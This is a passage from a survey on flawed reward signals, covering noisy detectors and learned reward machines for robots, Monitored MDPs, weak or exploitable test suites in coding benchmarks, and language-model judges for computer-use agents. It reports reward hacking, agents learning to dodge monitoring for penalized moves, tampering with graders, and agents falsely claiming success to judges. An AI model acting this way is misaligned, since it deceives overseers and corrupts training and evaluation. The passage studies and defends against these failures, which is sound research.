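Direct prediction did about as well as a robot with perfect event detection in all three tasks and in a fourth, where a robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour. A network with a memory but no reward machine made little progress on any of the four. For direct prediction in the gold mine, the researchers used a simple hand-made rule. Each of the other tasks required training a network on 2,000 episodes labelled with the true machine states.

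These results show that a better memory helps a robot decide what to do. However, all the robots received the true reward during training, which someone would have to provide in a real office. The results therefore do not show that a noisy detector can supply the reward.

### Learning the machine from noisy runs

Parac and colleagues removed a different requirement, that a designer write the reward machine by hand. Their method, Prob-IRM, works as follows:

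1. The robot makes many attempts. For each move, a sensor model gives the probability that each event occurred. The learner is also told, with certainty, whether each attempt succeeded, failed or remained unfinished.
2. The program samples ten definite sequences of events from each attempt, using those probabilities.
3. A logic-learning program searches for a short reward machine that classifies the sequences correctly. It pays a penalty for each sequence that it gets wrong, and the penalty is larger for sequences that come up often. It can therefore ignore rare sequences, which are more likely to be sensor errors.
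4. The robot trains on rewards from this machine, using the probability update. If the machine's final probabilities disagree too much with the known outcomes, the program learns a new machine.

In the main tests, only the sensor for the first required event could make errors, or two sensors when the robot could fetch coffee and mail in either order. An event they reported was real with probability 100%, 90% or 80%. Prob-IRM performed about as well as a hand-written machine on the coffee and coffee-and-mail tasks at all three levels. An older method that treated every detection as correct did well with perfect sensors and much worse with noisy ones.

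With 80% reliability, Prob-IRM did well when the robot had to visit up to three locations in order, but somewhat worse with four and far worse with five. Each additional event makes it less likely that a successful run contains no sensor error.

The learned machine did better than the hand-written one when all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy. With the hand-written machine, the small chance of detecting coffee and office at the same time added up over a run and could end the attempt before the robot had delivered anything. Both machines gave disappointing results with more realistic detectors, which the researchers trained on data from 1,000 random episodes.

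A learned reward machine can also leave out part of the goal. Parac and colleagues describe an office that the robot can reach only by passing the coffee machine. Every successful run therefore includes both passing the coffee machine and reaching the office, so the shortest reward machine that fits the data checks only whether the robot reached the office. If the building later got another door, this reward machine would reward the robot for arriving without coffee. More runs in the original building would not reveal the mistake.

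The method therefore still needs a reliable check of success during training. The learned machine helps by breaking the task into steps, so the robot can track its progress and receive rewards along the way.

### Rewards that do not always reach the learner

A reward can also be missing rather than wrong, as when a supervisor leaves the room. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) formalized this situation in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*. They split the problem into an environment, which generates the true reward, and a monitor, which determines what the learner receives:

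r̂ = M(r, monitor state, monitor action)

Here r is the true reward, and r̂ is either a number or the symbol ⊥, meaning "no reward shown". The monitor state might record whether the supervisor is present, and a monitor action might be asking for feedback. Monitoring can have its own reward, m, which may be negative. The learner should maximize the total of r + m over time, with later rewards discounted, even though it sees r̂ instead of r.

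A programmer might be tempted to replace ⊥ with 0. Suppose the robot can choose whether each move is monitored, at a cost c. A move with true reward r then appears to be worth r − c if monitored and 0 if not, so the most the robot can appear to earn from it is:

max(r − c, 0)

A move with a true reward of −10 appears to carry no penalty when the robot makes it unobserved. The robot therefore learns to seek monitoring for good moves and avoid it for bad ones.

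Parisi and colleagues illustrate this with three locations, A, B and C, and free monitoring. A round trip between A and B includes one move worth −10 and one worth +2, for a true total of −8. A round trip between B and C includes moves worth −1 and +1, for a total of 0. If the robot hides the negative moves, the A-B trip appears to be worth 2 and the B-C trip 1, so it chooses the A-B trip and loses 8.

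This incentive to hide exists only if true rewards can be negative. If every reward is 0 or 1, replacing ⊥ with 0 penalizes unobserved successes, such as the email sent through a web page that the log did not cover.

### Algorithms for missing rewards

Parisi and colleagues tested five ways of handling ⊥ in a nine-square grid. All five used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and monitoring subtracted 0.2 per move. A second version added squares with a reward of −10. In a third, the robot had to press a button to switch monitoring on or off.

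| Treatment of a missing reward | What the robot learned | Versions solved |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | To ignore penalties by crossing those squares unmonitored | None |
| Skip the update | To keep paying for monitoring, and to move at random when it was off | None |
| Estimate task rewards and monitoring costs separately, then add them | To push against a wall in one corner of the button version | 2 of 3 |
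| Estimate them separately and put the task first | To reach the goal without switching off the monitor | 2 of 3 |
| Use the average reward seen earlier for the same state and action | To reach the goal safely and cheaply | 3 of 3 |

The last method works because its average does not depend on whether the monitor is on. Once the robot has seen the penalty for a square, it applies the same penalty when it crosses that square with the monitor off.

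Parisi and colleagues prove that this method converges to an optimal policy when the numbers of states and actions are finite, given suitable exploration and step sizes and three further conditions:

- The robot can reach every combination of environment and monitor states from every other.
- For each state and action in the environment, the robot can sometimes see the reward.
- The monitor is truthful, so r̂ is always either the true reward or ⊥.

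With enough observations, each average then approaches the true expected reward, and the problem becomes an ordinary one.

To meet these conditions in the coffee task, the method needs the reward machine's state as well as the robot's position. With position alone, the average reward for entering the office mixes deliveries with empty-handed arrivals. A detector that reports false coffee events violates the truthfulness condition, and collecting more observations only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong average.

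The proof also assumes that the robot keeps exploring, which common methods may not ensure. Many of them assign a high value to anything untried until evidence lowers it. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin nearby and a large one far away, where the robot sees a coin's value only if it takes a penalty for pressing a button. If it never presses the button, it gets no evidence to lower its estimate for the small coin, so it keeps collecting the small coin.

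Their algorithm instead finds the state and action that the robot has tried together least often. The robot goes to that state and takes that action whenever log(t)/N exceeds a threshold, where t is the number of steps so far and N is the number of times it has tried that combination. Otherwise, it takes the action that currently seems best. The robot explores less often over time but never stops, and the researchers prove that it converges to an optimal policy even though it does not always see its rewards.

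### Rewards that nobody will ever show

If the robot can never see the reward for an action, it cannot learn from experience whether the action is good. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* handles this case by assuming the worst about such rewards. The resulting policy has the best possible worst-case performance, but the robot may avoid a harmless action forever. The paper also gives the first bound on how much experience an algorithm needs in this setting.

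Another option is to generalize from similar situations. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* used a simulated robot that watered plants throughout a room but could see its rewards only in the left half. A neural network learned to predict the rewards there, and the robot then watered plants about equally well in both halves. Without generalization, nobody could guarantee a good policy for the right half.

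But when the researchers placed cacti only in the right half, the robot watered them about as often as the other plants, although watering a cactus had a true reward of −1. The network's training had included no rewards for watering a cactus.

To make the robot more cautious, the researchers trained 500 reward networks from different random starting points. Their scores for unfamiliar plants tended to differ. At each training step, the program drew ten networks at random and improved the policy using the one that gave it the lowest score. This reduced watering by about 80% for the unfamiliar plant that the original robot had watered most, while the robot watered ordinary plants slightly more often.

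## Program repairs scored by test suites

The reward function for a coding agent is usually a test suite, a collection of short programs that each run the agent's code on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. Unlike the office robot's reward function, which could miss an event or register one that never happened, this one has access to every line of code the agent wrote. A computer can run the finished program as often as the designer likes, but not on every possible input. Users will supply many inputs that the tests don't cover, so a large part of the goal goes unchecked even though nothing is hidden.

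### From a bug report to a reward

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, grades agents in the way that many training sets now do. Each task comes from a bug report or feature request, called an issue, that the developers of an open-source Python project have already resolved. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. It does not receive the tests.
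2. The agent edits the code. Its set of edits is called a patch.
3. The grading program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. One group fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other group passes on the old code and should still pass, which shows that the patch has not broken anything else.

When developers train agents on program repair tasks, the reward is typically 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Some training programs instead use the fraction of tests passed as the reward. Developers can also use test results to select examples for an agent to imitate, so the tests determine what it learns even without reinforcement learning.

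### A function that passes three tests

Suppose an agent must write a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Leap years are divisible by 4, but a year that ends a century, such as 1900, must also be divisible by 400. The test suite calls a function named `is_leap_year` and checks that 2024 and 2000 are leap years and that 2023 is not. The task description doesn't mention the function's name.

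| Program | Tests passed | Proxy reward | Wrong answers for 2000–2399 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the full rule | 3 of 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Checks only whether the year is divisible by 4 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Answers yes for 2000 and 2024 and no for every other year | 3 of 3 | 1 | 95 | 0 |
| Applies the full rule, but calls the function `leap_year` | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second program contains an unintended error, and the third is a list of the tested answers. Both receive the same reward as the correct program, so training does not favor the correct one.

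A large test suite can still miss a program's mistakes. The second program is wrong only for 2100, 2200 and 2300. Testing 100 different years chosen at random from the 400 would miss all three mistakes 42% of the time, whereas testing 2100 alone would show that the program is wrong.

### Weak tests, strict tests and exposed graders

Weak tests accept wrong programs, as in the second and third rows. The real cases include security options that reject only the inputs used in the tests, and fixes that handle only some of the situations in the issue. In a few tasks, the tests check only unrelated work that the original developers had submitted along with the fix, so a patch can pass without addressing the issue.

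Over-strict tests reject correct programs, as in the last row. In one SWE-bench task, a diagram tool must be changed to take account of Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description doesn't mention, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails before any test of its behaviour runs. In another task, the tests cover three bugs but the description mentions only one.

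If the tests run in the same workspace where the agent worked, the agent may also be able to change the files or software the tests depend on. Running the tests somewhere the agent cannot reach solves this problem. Better test inputs would not help, because the agent can change the result without changing how the program behaves.

### How often do wrong patches pass?

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 with the help of software engineers. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) took 49 of these tasks and asked language models to write patches that would pass the tests without resolving the issue. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the official fix on the same inputs, and counted a task as hackable if at least one patch behaved differently from the fix.

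| Attacking model | Hackable tasks | Tasks where the difference appears on an input stated in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown any of the official fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The first version of the paper, from June 2026, reported a rate of 28.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. Rajan lowered it after finding that three of the 14 supposedly hackable tasks had accepted only the official fix or a trivial variation of it. A valid patch may also differ from the official fix, so the last column is safer to rely on. The 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

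Exploits are also common in tasks where an agent works at a command line. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 1,860 such tasks from five benchmarks. The researchers told three leading models to look for shortcuts but did not let them read the grader's code. The models found exploits in 409 tasks, or 22%. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, they found exploits in 47 of 89 tasks. A language model decided which passing attempts were exploits, and the researchers found no mistakes when they checked the first 49 affected tasks by hand.

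Neither audit measures how often agents submit wrong patches when nobody asks them to. Rajan examined this with SWE-smith, a public set of 5,016 attempts that had passed their tests and served as training data for a coding agent. Of 873 attempts that Rajan ran alongside the official fix, 19.4% gave a different result on a case described in the issue. A language model reviewed these and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes and most of the other differences to be harmless, such as a different order of results. The same method gave 5.4% in a second training set, and a similar method gave 2.3% in a third.

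Rajan confirmed only 12 (0.9%) of 1,344 passing patches by top models as wrong on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark. But TestJack, another audit that Rajan cites, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on DeepSWE. The two audits used different models and attempts, and Rajan's rule for confirming an error was much stricter. Estimates of how often agents pass with wrong code therefore depend heavily on how an auditor decides what is wrong. In Rajan's audits of training data and leaderboards, all of those decisions came from language models.

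There is only modest evidence that weak tests inflate benchmark scores. Across 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, agents' pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Claude Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of similar difficulty. The gap was almost as large, at 27.1 points, for all tasks where Sonnet 5.5 could pass the tests by any means, so most of the difference reflects which tasks a model can pass at all.

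### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, mainly because of over-strict tests and leaked answers. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

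They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description did not request. The remaining 5.1% had other faults. The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model would be unlikely to score much above 84% without some information about what the tests required.

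The projects in SWE-bench are public, and every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. One task's tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which its description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter with that name. The tests for such tasks measure memory as well as programming skill.

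OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, some by overly strict tests or vague descriptions and others by tests that covered too little. According to Rajan, the benchmark's maintainers then spent 404 engineering hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. In a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired version, Rajan still found 23 whose tests accepted a wrong patch.

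### Would a maintainer merge the change?

A patch that fixes the bug may still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers, who decide whether to merge a proposed change (a pull request, or PR) into the official code. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who or what had written each one. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that their projects had already merged.

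Some rejected patches were badly written or did not follow the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the issue. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so later models may do better.

The coding company Cognition built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe 150 tasks written by more than 20 maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each. For every task, the maintainer lists the faults that would prevent a merge. A patch with any of these scores 0, and other patches receive a weighted score for quality. The grading goes beyond ordinary tests in several ways:

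- The agent's own tests must fail on the original code. Otherwise they would not detect the bug.
- The patch must stay within limits on which files it changes and how much.
- A language model can adapt the tests to the names the agent chose, so that a correct solution does not fail for a superficial reason.
- A language model judges qualities such as readability.

One task shows why tests alone would not be enough. The task is to make a program print all its warnings through a single function. For a warning several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was the same as if every line had gone through the function, so no test of the output could detect the difference. But if someone later changed how the function prints warnings, only the first line would change. The maintainer had made this a reason to refuse the patch.

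Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set in June and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks in October. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on this version, compared with 54.6% on the previous one. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than rival benchmarks, but they apply the figure to false positives in one place and to all misclassifications in another.

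FrontierCode measures more of the true goal than a test suite does, but it would be an expensive source of rewards because each task takes 40 hours of an expert's time and a training set may need thousands of tasks. Training against the criteria that a language model judges could also teach a model to satisfy a weak judge, as Mahmoud and colleagues found with rubrics.

### Training on leaky and hardened tests

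Weak tests need not ruin training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how much harm they did in one setting, after preregistering the design and main criteria. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 250 problems from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. In the leaky version, an attempt earned a reward for passing those tests. In the hardened version, it instead had to pass about 105 extra tests per problem from another project, MBPP+. Zhang ran each version five times, for 400 training steps each time, and kept everything else the same.

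Zhang then graded both versions with the extra tests on 292 problems that neither had trained on. The hardened version scored 0.20 percentage points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided in advance to accept a loss below 1.5 points, and the upper bound was 0.75 points. But training had improved both versions by only about two points, so the result still allows for a loss of roughly a third of that gain.

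The leaky version collected 8.37 points more reward during training but was not measurably more skilled. A designer who watched only the reward would have overestimated how much the model had learned.

Wrongly accepted solutions did not become more common during training. Among the attempts that earned a reward in the leaky version, 14.5% failed the extra tests in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference too small to count as growth. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models. The share stayed flat in Llama-3.2-1B and fell slightly in a DeepSeek model. Runs of 800 steps with these two models showed no growth either, although a rise of four percentage points would have gone undetected in the Llama runs about 63% of the time.

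Zhang classified all 2,821 of these solutions from the main experiment under written rules and confirmed 47.6% as genuine errors, with a confidence interval from 36% to 61%. Many of the others failed because of mistakes in the extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits, so the hardened suite rejected some correct solutions.

### Why the errors did not spread

The growth equation used earlier for exploits predicts this flat line. The exploit in that example spread because the verifier accepted it more often than correct work. Here the original tests accept nearly all correct programs, so a wrong program can at best earn the same reward as a correct one. Wrong programs that earn this reward then grow at the same relative rate as correct ones, so their share of the rewarded programs stays constant.

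Zhang's evidence also suggests that training with weak tests mainly left the models' existing mistakes uncorrected, and that the models did not learn new ways to exploit them. Before training, the three models already produced the same kinds of wrong output on most of the problems where errors persisted. On the problem with the most confirmed errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so training had not settled on a single one.

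Wrong programs could become more common through training in one way. The training method compares groups of eight attempts at the same problem. In 11.9% of the groups where at least one attempt passed the original tests, every passing attempt failed the extra ones, so training reinforced only programs that the extra tests reject. This should happen more often on hard problems, where the model rarely finds a correct solution.

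The average may also hide harm on particular problems. On held-out problems with weak original tests, the leaky version of the Qwen model did 1.6 points worse than the hardened version. But Zhang had not planned this comparison, and the leaky version of the DeepSeek model did better than its hardened version by a similar amount.

### Runs in which hacking grew

Exploitation did grow in other experiments, including Mahmoud and colleagues' training with rubrics. A rubric gives partial credit, unlike a pass-or-fail test, so an answer that meets the criteria only superficially can score higher than an honest one.

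Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, produced the same effect with a simple search program and no language model. The program chose among ready-made answers to arithmetic questions, kept those with the highest rewards and altered them. A faulty checker accepted any answer whose first number was right, even if the final answer was wrong, and some of the ready-made answers already exploited this. With that checker, the program's average reward reached 0.967 while only 15% of its answers were correct. With a strict checker, the average reward and the fraction of correct answers were both 0.762.

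Test suites may also miss more errors in longer programs. Zhang cites a study by Zhao and colleagues in which the gap between passing the visible checks and meeting the full requirements widened by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. Zhang's problems were short, the models were small, and the wrong programs were not attempts to game the tests, so his result is weak evidence about a capable agent that works for hours on a large project and can look for ways around its tests. An agent that learns to cheat on its tests may also cheat on other tasks.

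### Testing the tests with wrong programs

A designer can look for weak tests before training by writing programs that are known to be wrong and checking whether the suite accepts them. Software engineers call the automated version of this fuzzing. Ray applied it to a small code verifier with 100 deliberately wrong programs and added one safeguard at a time:

| Verifier | Wrong programs accepted |
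|---|---|
| Runs a few visible tests, and also accepts the right answer as printed text | 55% |
| Requires the function to return the right value | 26% |
| Also runs hidden tests on other inputs | 0% |

The last figure does not mean that the verifier was perfect, because Ray wrote the wrong programs for five simple functions, with the kinds of mistakes that the safeguards were meant to catch. The hidden tests helped because they covered new inputs. Many of SWE-bench's tests are weak even though they are also hidden from the agent.

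Making a verifier stricter can also narrow the range of answers it handles. Ray compared two publicly available tools for checking mathematical answers. The stricter one accepted none of 60 wrong answers, while the other accepted 10. But the stricter tool could process only 76 of the 100 answers in the sample, while the other could process 90. Neither tool rejected a correct answer.

Rajan used a related method for tasks in which an agent submits scientific results. A program took the correct results, damaged them in known ways, such as by rescaling the numbers or shuffling the rows, and submitted them to the grader. Five of 40 graders accepted results that were clearly wrong. Rajan's attacks using language models had not exposed any of these five, perhaps because an attacker looks for a shortcut, while this method tests how much error a grader tolerates.

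Language models can write additional tests, but those tests need checking. In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the new tests with a clear result failed on the official fix, so they would have penalized correct work. Rajan also used a language model to assess whether the new tests blocked the known exploits. Its output was yes for seven of eight tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one. Rajan later kept only tests that the official fix passed and the wrong fix failed, and obtained such a test for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes found in the SWE-smith data.

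### Repeated attack and repair

A single round of repairs often leaves other exploits open. Zeng and colleagues therefore automated the whole process:

1. A program moves the grader into a separate workspace and copies over only the files that it needs to examine.
2. A language model that can read the grader's code tries to get full marks without doing the task.
3. If it succeeds, another language model changes the grader or the list of files to copy.
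4. Three checks protect honest work. A reviewer confirms that the task still has the same requirements, earlier honest solutions must still pass, and an agent that has not seen the grader must be able to solve the task afresh.
5. The attacker then tries again on the repaired version.

Zeng and colleagues ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, using a fairly weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, for both. They then tested the results with stronger models. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded.

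| Version of the tasks | Honest attempts | Attacks without hints | Attacks with published exploits as hints | Attacks with access to the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Grader moved to a separate workspace | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After repeated attack and repair | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Moving the grader stopped most of the attacks based on published exploits but hardly any by an attacker who could read the grader's code. The repeated repairs also stopped some of the attacks with access to the code, although nearly two-thirds still succeeded. A single repair was less effective. When the researchers collected up to 15 successful attacks per task and made one repair that had to pass the checks on honest work, 83.3% of the attacks with access to the code still succeeded.

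Without the checks on honest work, the repeated repairs lowered the success rate of those attacks to 57.5%, but honest attempts succeeded only 71.2% of the time. Many of the repairs that blocked exploits also rejected good solutions.

Zeng and colleagues have not yet trained an agent on the repaired tasks. In Zhang's experiment, better tests made the reward more accurate but did little to improve the agent's skill. Rajan cites one project, Arctic-SWE, that strengthened the tests in three larger training sets and reported better results from training.

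## Computer-use agents scored by scripts and recorded screenshots

A computer-use agent operates a desktop or web browser by mouse and keyboard. At each step it receives a screenshot and chooses an action, such as clicking a point on the screen or pressing Ctrl+C. A coding agent's work ends up in files that a test suite can run, but desktop work may end up in a spreadsheet, a browser setting or an online account, and no single test covers them all. Developers therefore either write a separate script for each task or have a language model judge the recorded screenshots and actions.

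### A script for every task

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, built a benchmark of 369 tasks on a virtual machine running the Ubuntu operating system. The tasks involve ordinary programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice, and the scoring works as follows:

1. The benchmark program restores a saved copy of the machine and sets up the task, for example by opening a half-finished spreadsheet.
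2. The agent acts until it declares the task finished or impossible, or runs out of steps.
3. The program saves open files or restarts an application, so that the results are in a readable place.
4. A "getter" function fetches the evidence, such as the finished spreadsheet or the browser's cookies.
5. An "evaluator" function compares the evidence with the requirements and returns a reward between 0 and 1.

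If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, for example, the script reads Chrome's cookie data and checks whether any of Amazon's are left. Branavan and colleagues did not use such scripts for their Windows articles in 2009, and OSWorld gives an idea of how much work they would have taken. Its 369 tasks needed 134 different evaluation functions, and writing and testing the check for one task took about two hours on average. For the email program Thunderbird, OSWorld's researchers needed reverse-engineering tools to decrypt the account details.

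Thirty of the tasks are impossible, often because they involve a feature that doesn't exist, and the agent earns the reward by declaring them impossible. An agent that did this for every task would score 8.1%, more than most of the models scored in 2024. The best model that year scored 12.24%, compared with 72.36% for people. By 2026, GPT-5.4 had scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark.

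### OpenComputer's fraction of checks passed

Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, automated the writing of checks. For each of 33 desktop applications, a coding agent works out where the application keeps its data and writes commands that report it. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks with an average of 6.9 checks each, and the reward is:

R = (number of checks passed) / (number of checks)

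One task is to create three nested collections in Zotero, a program for organizing references. "Papers" should contain "Vision", which should contain "Object Detection". The paper lists five checks, three for whether the collections exist and two for whether they are nested correctly. An agent that creates all three collections without nesting them passes three of the five checks and earns 0.6.

Partial credit gives the agent something to learn from when it rarely completes a whole task. But the average reward then overstates how often the agent completes the task. GPT-5.4 earned an average reward of 88.4% but completed 68.3% of the tasks.

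The checks can also be looser than the instructions. In another task, the agent must arrange a piano melody for four instruments, with particular pitches for the viola and cello. The paper lists nine representative checks, which cover the number of notes, the instruments and the dynamics but not the pitches, so an arrangement with wrong pitches could pass all nine.

### Valid solutions, side effects and tasks without a script

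Scripts often reject solutions that their authors did not think of. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, reviewed the verdicts of OSWorld-Verified's scripts on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found no mistakes among the attempts that the scripts had accepted. But two reviewers agreed that 34 of the rejected attempts had also succeeded, which means that the scripts rejected about one successful attempt in seven. Three of the cases they describe are:

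- The agent switched Chrome to Korean with typed commands, while the script assumed that it would use the settings menu.
- The agent had to name a photo after the mountain it showed and chose "Mount Huashan.jpg". The script accepted "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg", among other names, but not this one.
- The agent had to add a column to a table that occupied columns A and B. It used column D, and the script looked only at column C.

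Some scripts score tasks incorrectly. Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 easy tasks and compared the scripts' results with a language model's verdicts. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the scripts were wrong in 76 of these. In one case, an agent correctly tagged three photos, but four of the script's ten checks failed because it looked for the tags in the wrong database file. An automatic repair process fixed 68 of the 76 errors.

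Side effects are harder to deal with, because a script normally checks only what its author listed. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) acknowledges that its checks would accept an agent that created the requested record and then a duplicate, so the researchers reviewed the agents' logs separately. On tasks that only asked for information, one agent made unrequested changes in 9 of 465 attempts and another in 2 of 466. Such changes were rare in these tests, but a reward that ignores them does not discourage them during training.

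One solution is to compare everything in the final state with the expected result. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) does this for 507 simulated business cases, and the comparison catches duplicate records and changes to unrelated ones. This works because the designers can specify the whole contents of a simulated company database. On a real desktop, programs constantly write logs and temporary files, so two correct attempts rarely leave the machine in the same state.

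Some tasks have requirements that no script can reliably check. Wei and colleagues set aside 17 tasks with at least one such requirement. In a drawing program, for example, a script can confirm that a diagram contains two boxes and an arrow, but it may not be able to confirm that the arrow visibly connects them. This count understates the problem, because the task-writing process favoured goals that a script could check. A request to make a slide look more professional has no definite final state for a script to check.

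### Judges that work from a recording

A passive judge bases its verdict only on the recorded trajectory. It is usually a language model given the task, some of the screenshots and often a list of the agent's actions, so it needs no new code for each task. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Cui and colleagues found that its verdicts matched human ones 73.8% of the time when it received only the last screenshot, and 83.7% when it received the last 15.

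Adding the agent's own text and actions raised the second figure slightly, to 84.7%. But for a weaker agent, the same addition lowered the judge's accuracy from 86.7% to 85.3%. Cui and colleagues attribute this drop to false statements in the weaker agent's reasoning.

Wei and colleagues compared scripts with passive judging by a language model on 120 attempts that people had also reviewed. The scripts matched the human verdict on 113 attempts, and the model did so on 95. Small visual differences caused some of the model's errors. In one spreadsheet, the agent had typed "alpha beta" into a single cell instead of putting the words in two adjacent cells, which looked almost right on the screen. The comparison favours scripts, though, because Wei and colleagues had already removed the tasks that scripts could not check.

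Screenshots can lead a judge to reject successful attempts and accept failed ones. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) describes a judge that rejected a successful attempt to play a video in full-screen mode because the playback controls were still visible. The benchmark's script instead compared the size of the window with the size of the screen. The same judge accepted an attempt that had turned on the wrong level of Chrome's protection against unsafe websites.

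### How accurate were the judges in AgentRewardBench?

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language-model judges on web tasks. Its 1,302 trajectories came from four models on five benchmarks, and six experts labelled them for success, side effects and pointless repetition. When a second expert relabelled some of them, the two agreed on success 89.3% of the time.

The main measure was precision, the share of accepted attempts that had really succeeded. Recall was the share of successful attempts that the verifier accepted. The table shows the benchmarks' own rules and four of the judges.

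| Verifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, with a text description of the final page | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the final screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, with a text description of the final page | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge based on Llama 3.3 | 52.5% | 82.4% |

No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the attempts that each one accepted were failures. The rules had the opposite weakness of rejecting successful attempts. For example, an agent asked for the national park closest to Maine's largest city might answer in a full sentence that names Acadia National Park, but the rule accepts only the park's name by itself.

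Several of the judges' mistakes came from believing the agent. One agent was supposed to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened a product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge accepted this. Another agent was supposed to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the basket, yet the judge described the cereal as purchased. The judges were also poor at recognizing side effects. When GPT-4o mini reported one, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time.

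These judges date from 2025. The experts' labels are open to dispute. A team led by Microsoft Research later rechecked 30 attempts that the experts had labelled successful and considered eight of them failures. In one, the agent was asked to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose a phone screenshot.

### Why a false positive costs more in training

In a one-off evaluation, a false positive only raises the agent's score a little. False negatives can distort the result more. On WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate was 55.1% according to the experts, 64.1% according to the GPT-4o judge, and 30.8% under the official rules.

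Some developers train the agent to imitate the attempts that the judge accepts. If the judge's precision is 70%, then 30% of those examples are failed attempts. In reinforcement learning, each false positive reinforces a failed attempt, while a false negative mostly wastes a successful one.

Precision also falls when the agent rarely succeeds:

precision = sT / (sT + (1 − s)F)

Here, s is the agent's success rate, T is the share of successes that the judge accepts, and F is the judge's false positive rate. About 27% of the attempts in AgentRewardBench succeeded, which implies that F was about 13.5% for the GPT-4o judge. With the same error rates, the judge's precision would drop to 24% for an agent that succeeds only 5% of the time, so about three-quarters of the rewarded attempts would be failures.

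If the errors were random, they would mainly slow learning, since the judge's Youden's index would still be about 0.70. The greater danger is that the judge accepts the agent's claims of success, and the agent can learn to make those claims more convincing.

Passive judges can still be useful for training. Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on about 6,000 synthetic tasks, using a different judge in each run. Every run raised the agent's success rate on OSWorld-Verified above its starting level of 22.4%, and passive judges that received more screenshots generally produced larger gains.

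One way to limit the damage from a judge's errors is to query the judge several times and accept an attempt only if every answer is positive. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes a system called ZeroGUI that does this. The method removes occasional false positives, but not mistakes that the judge makes every time.

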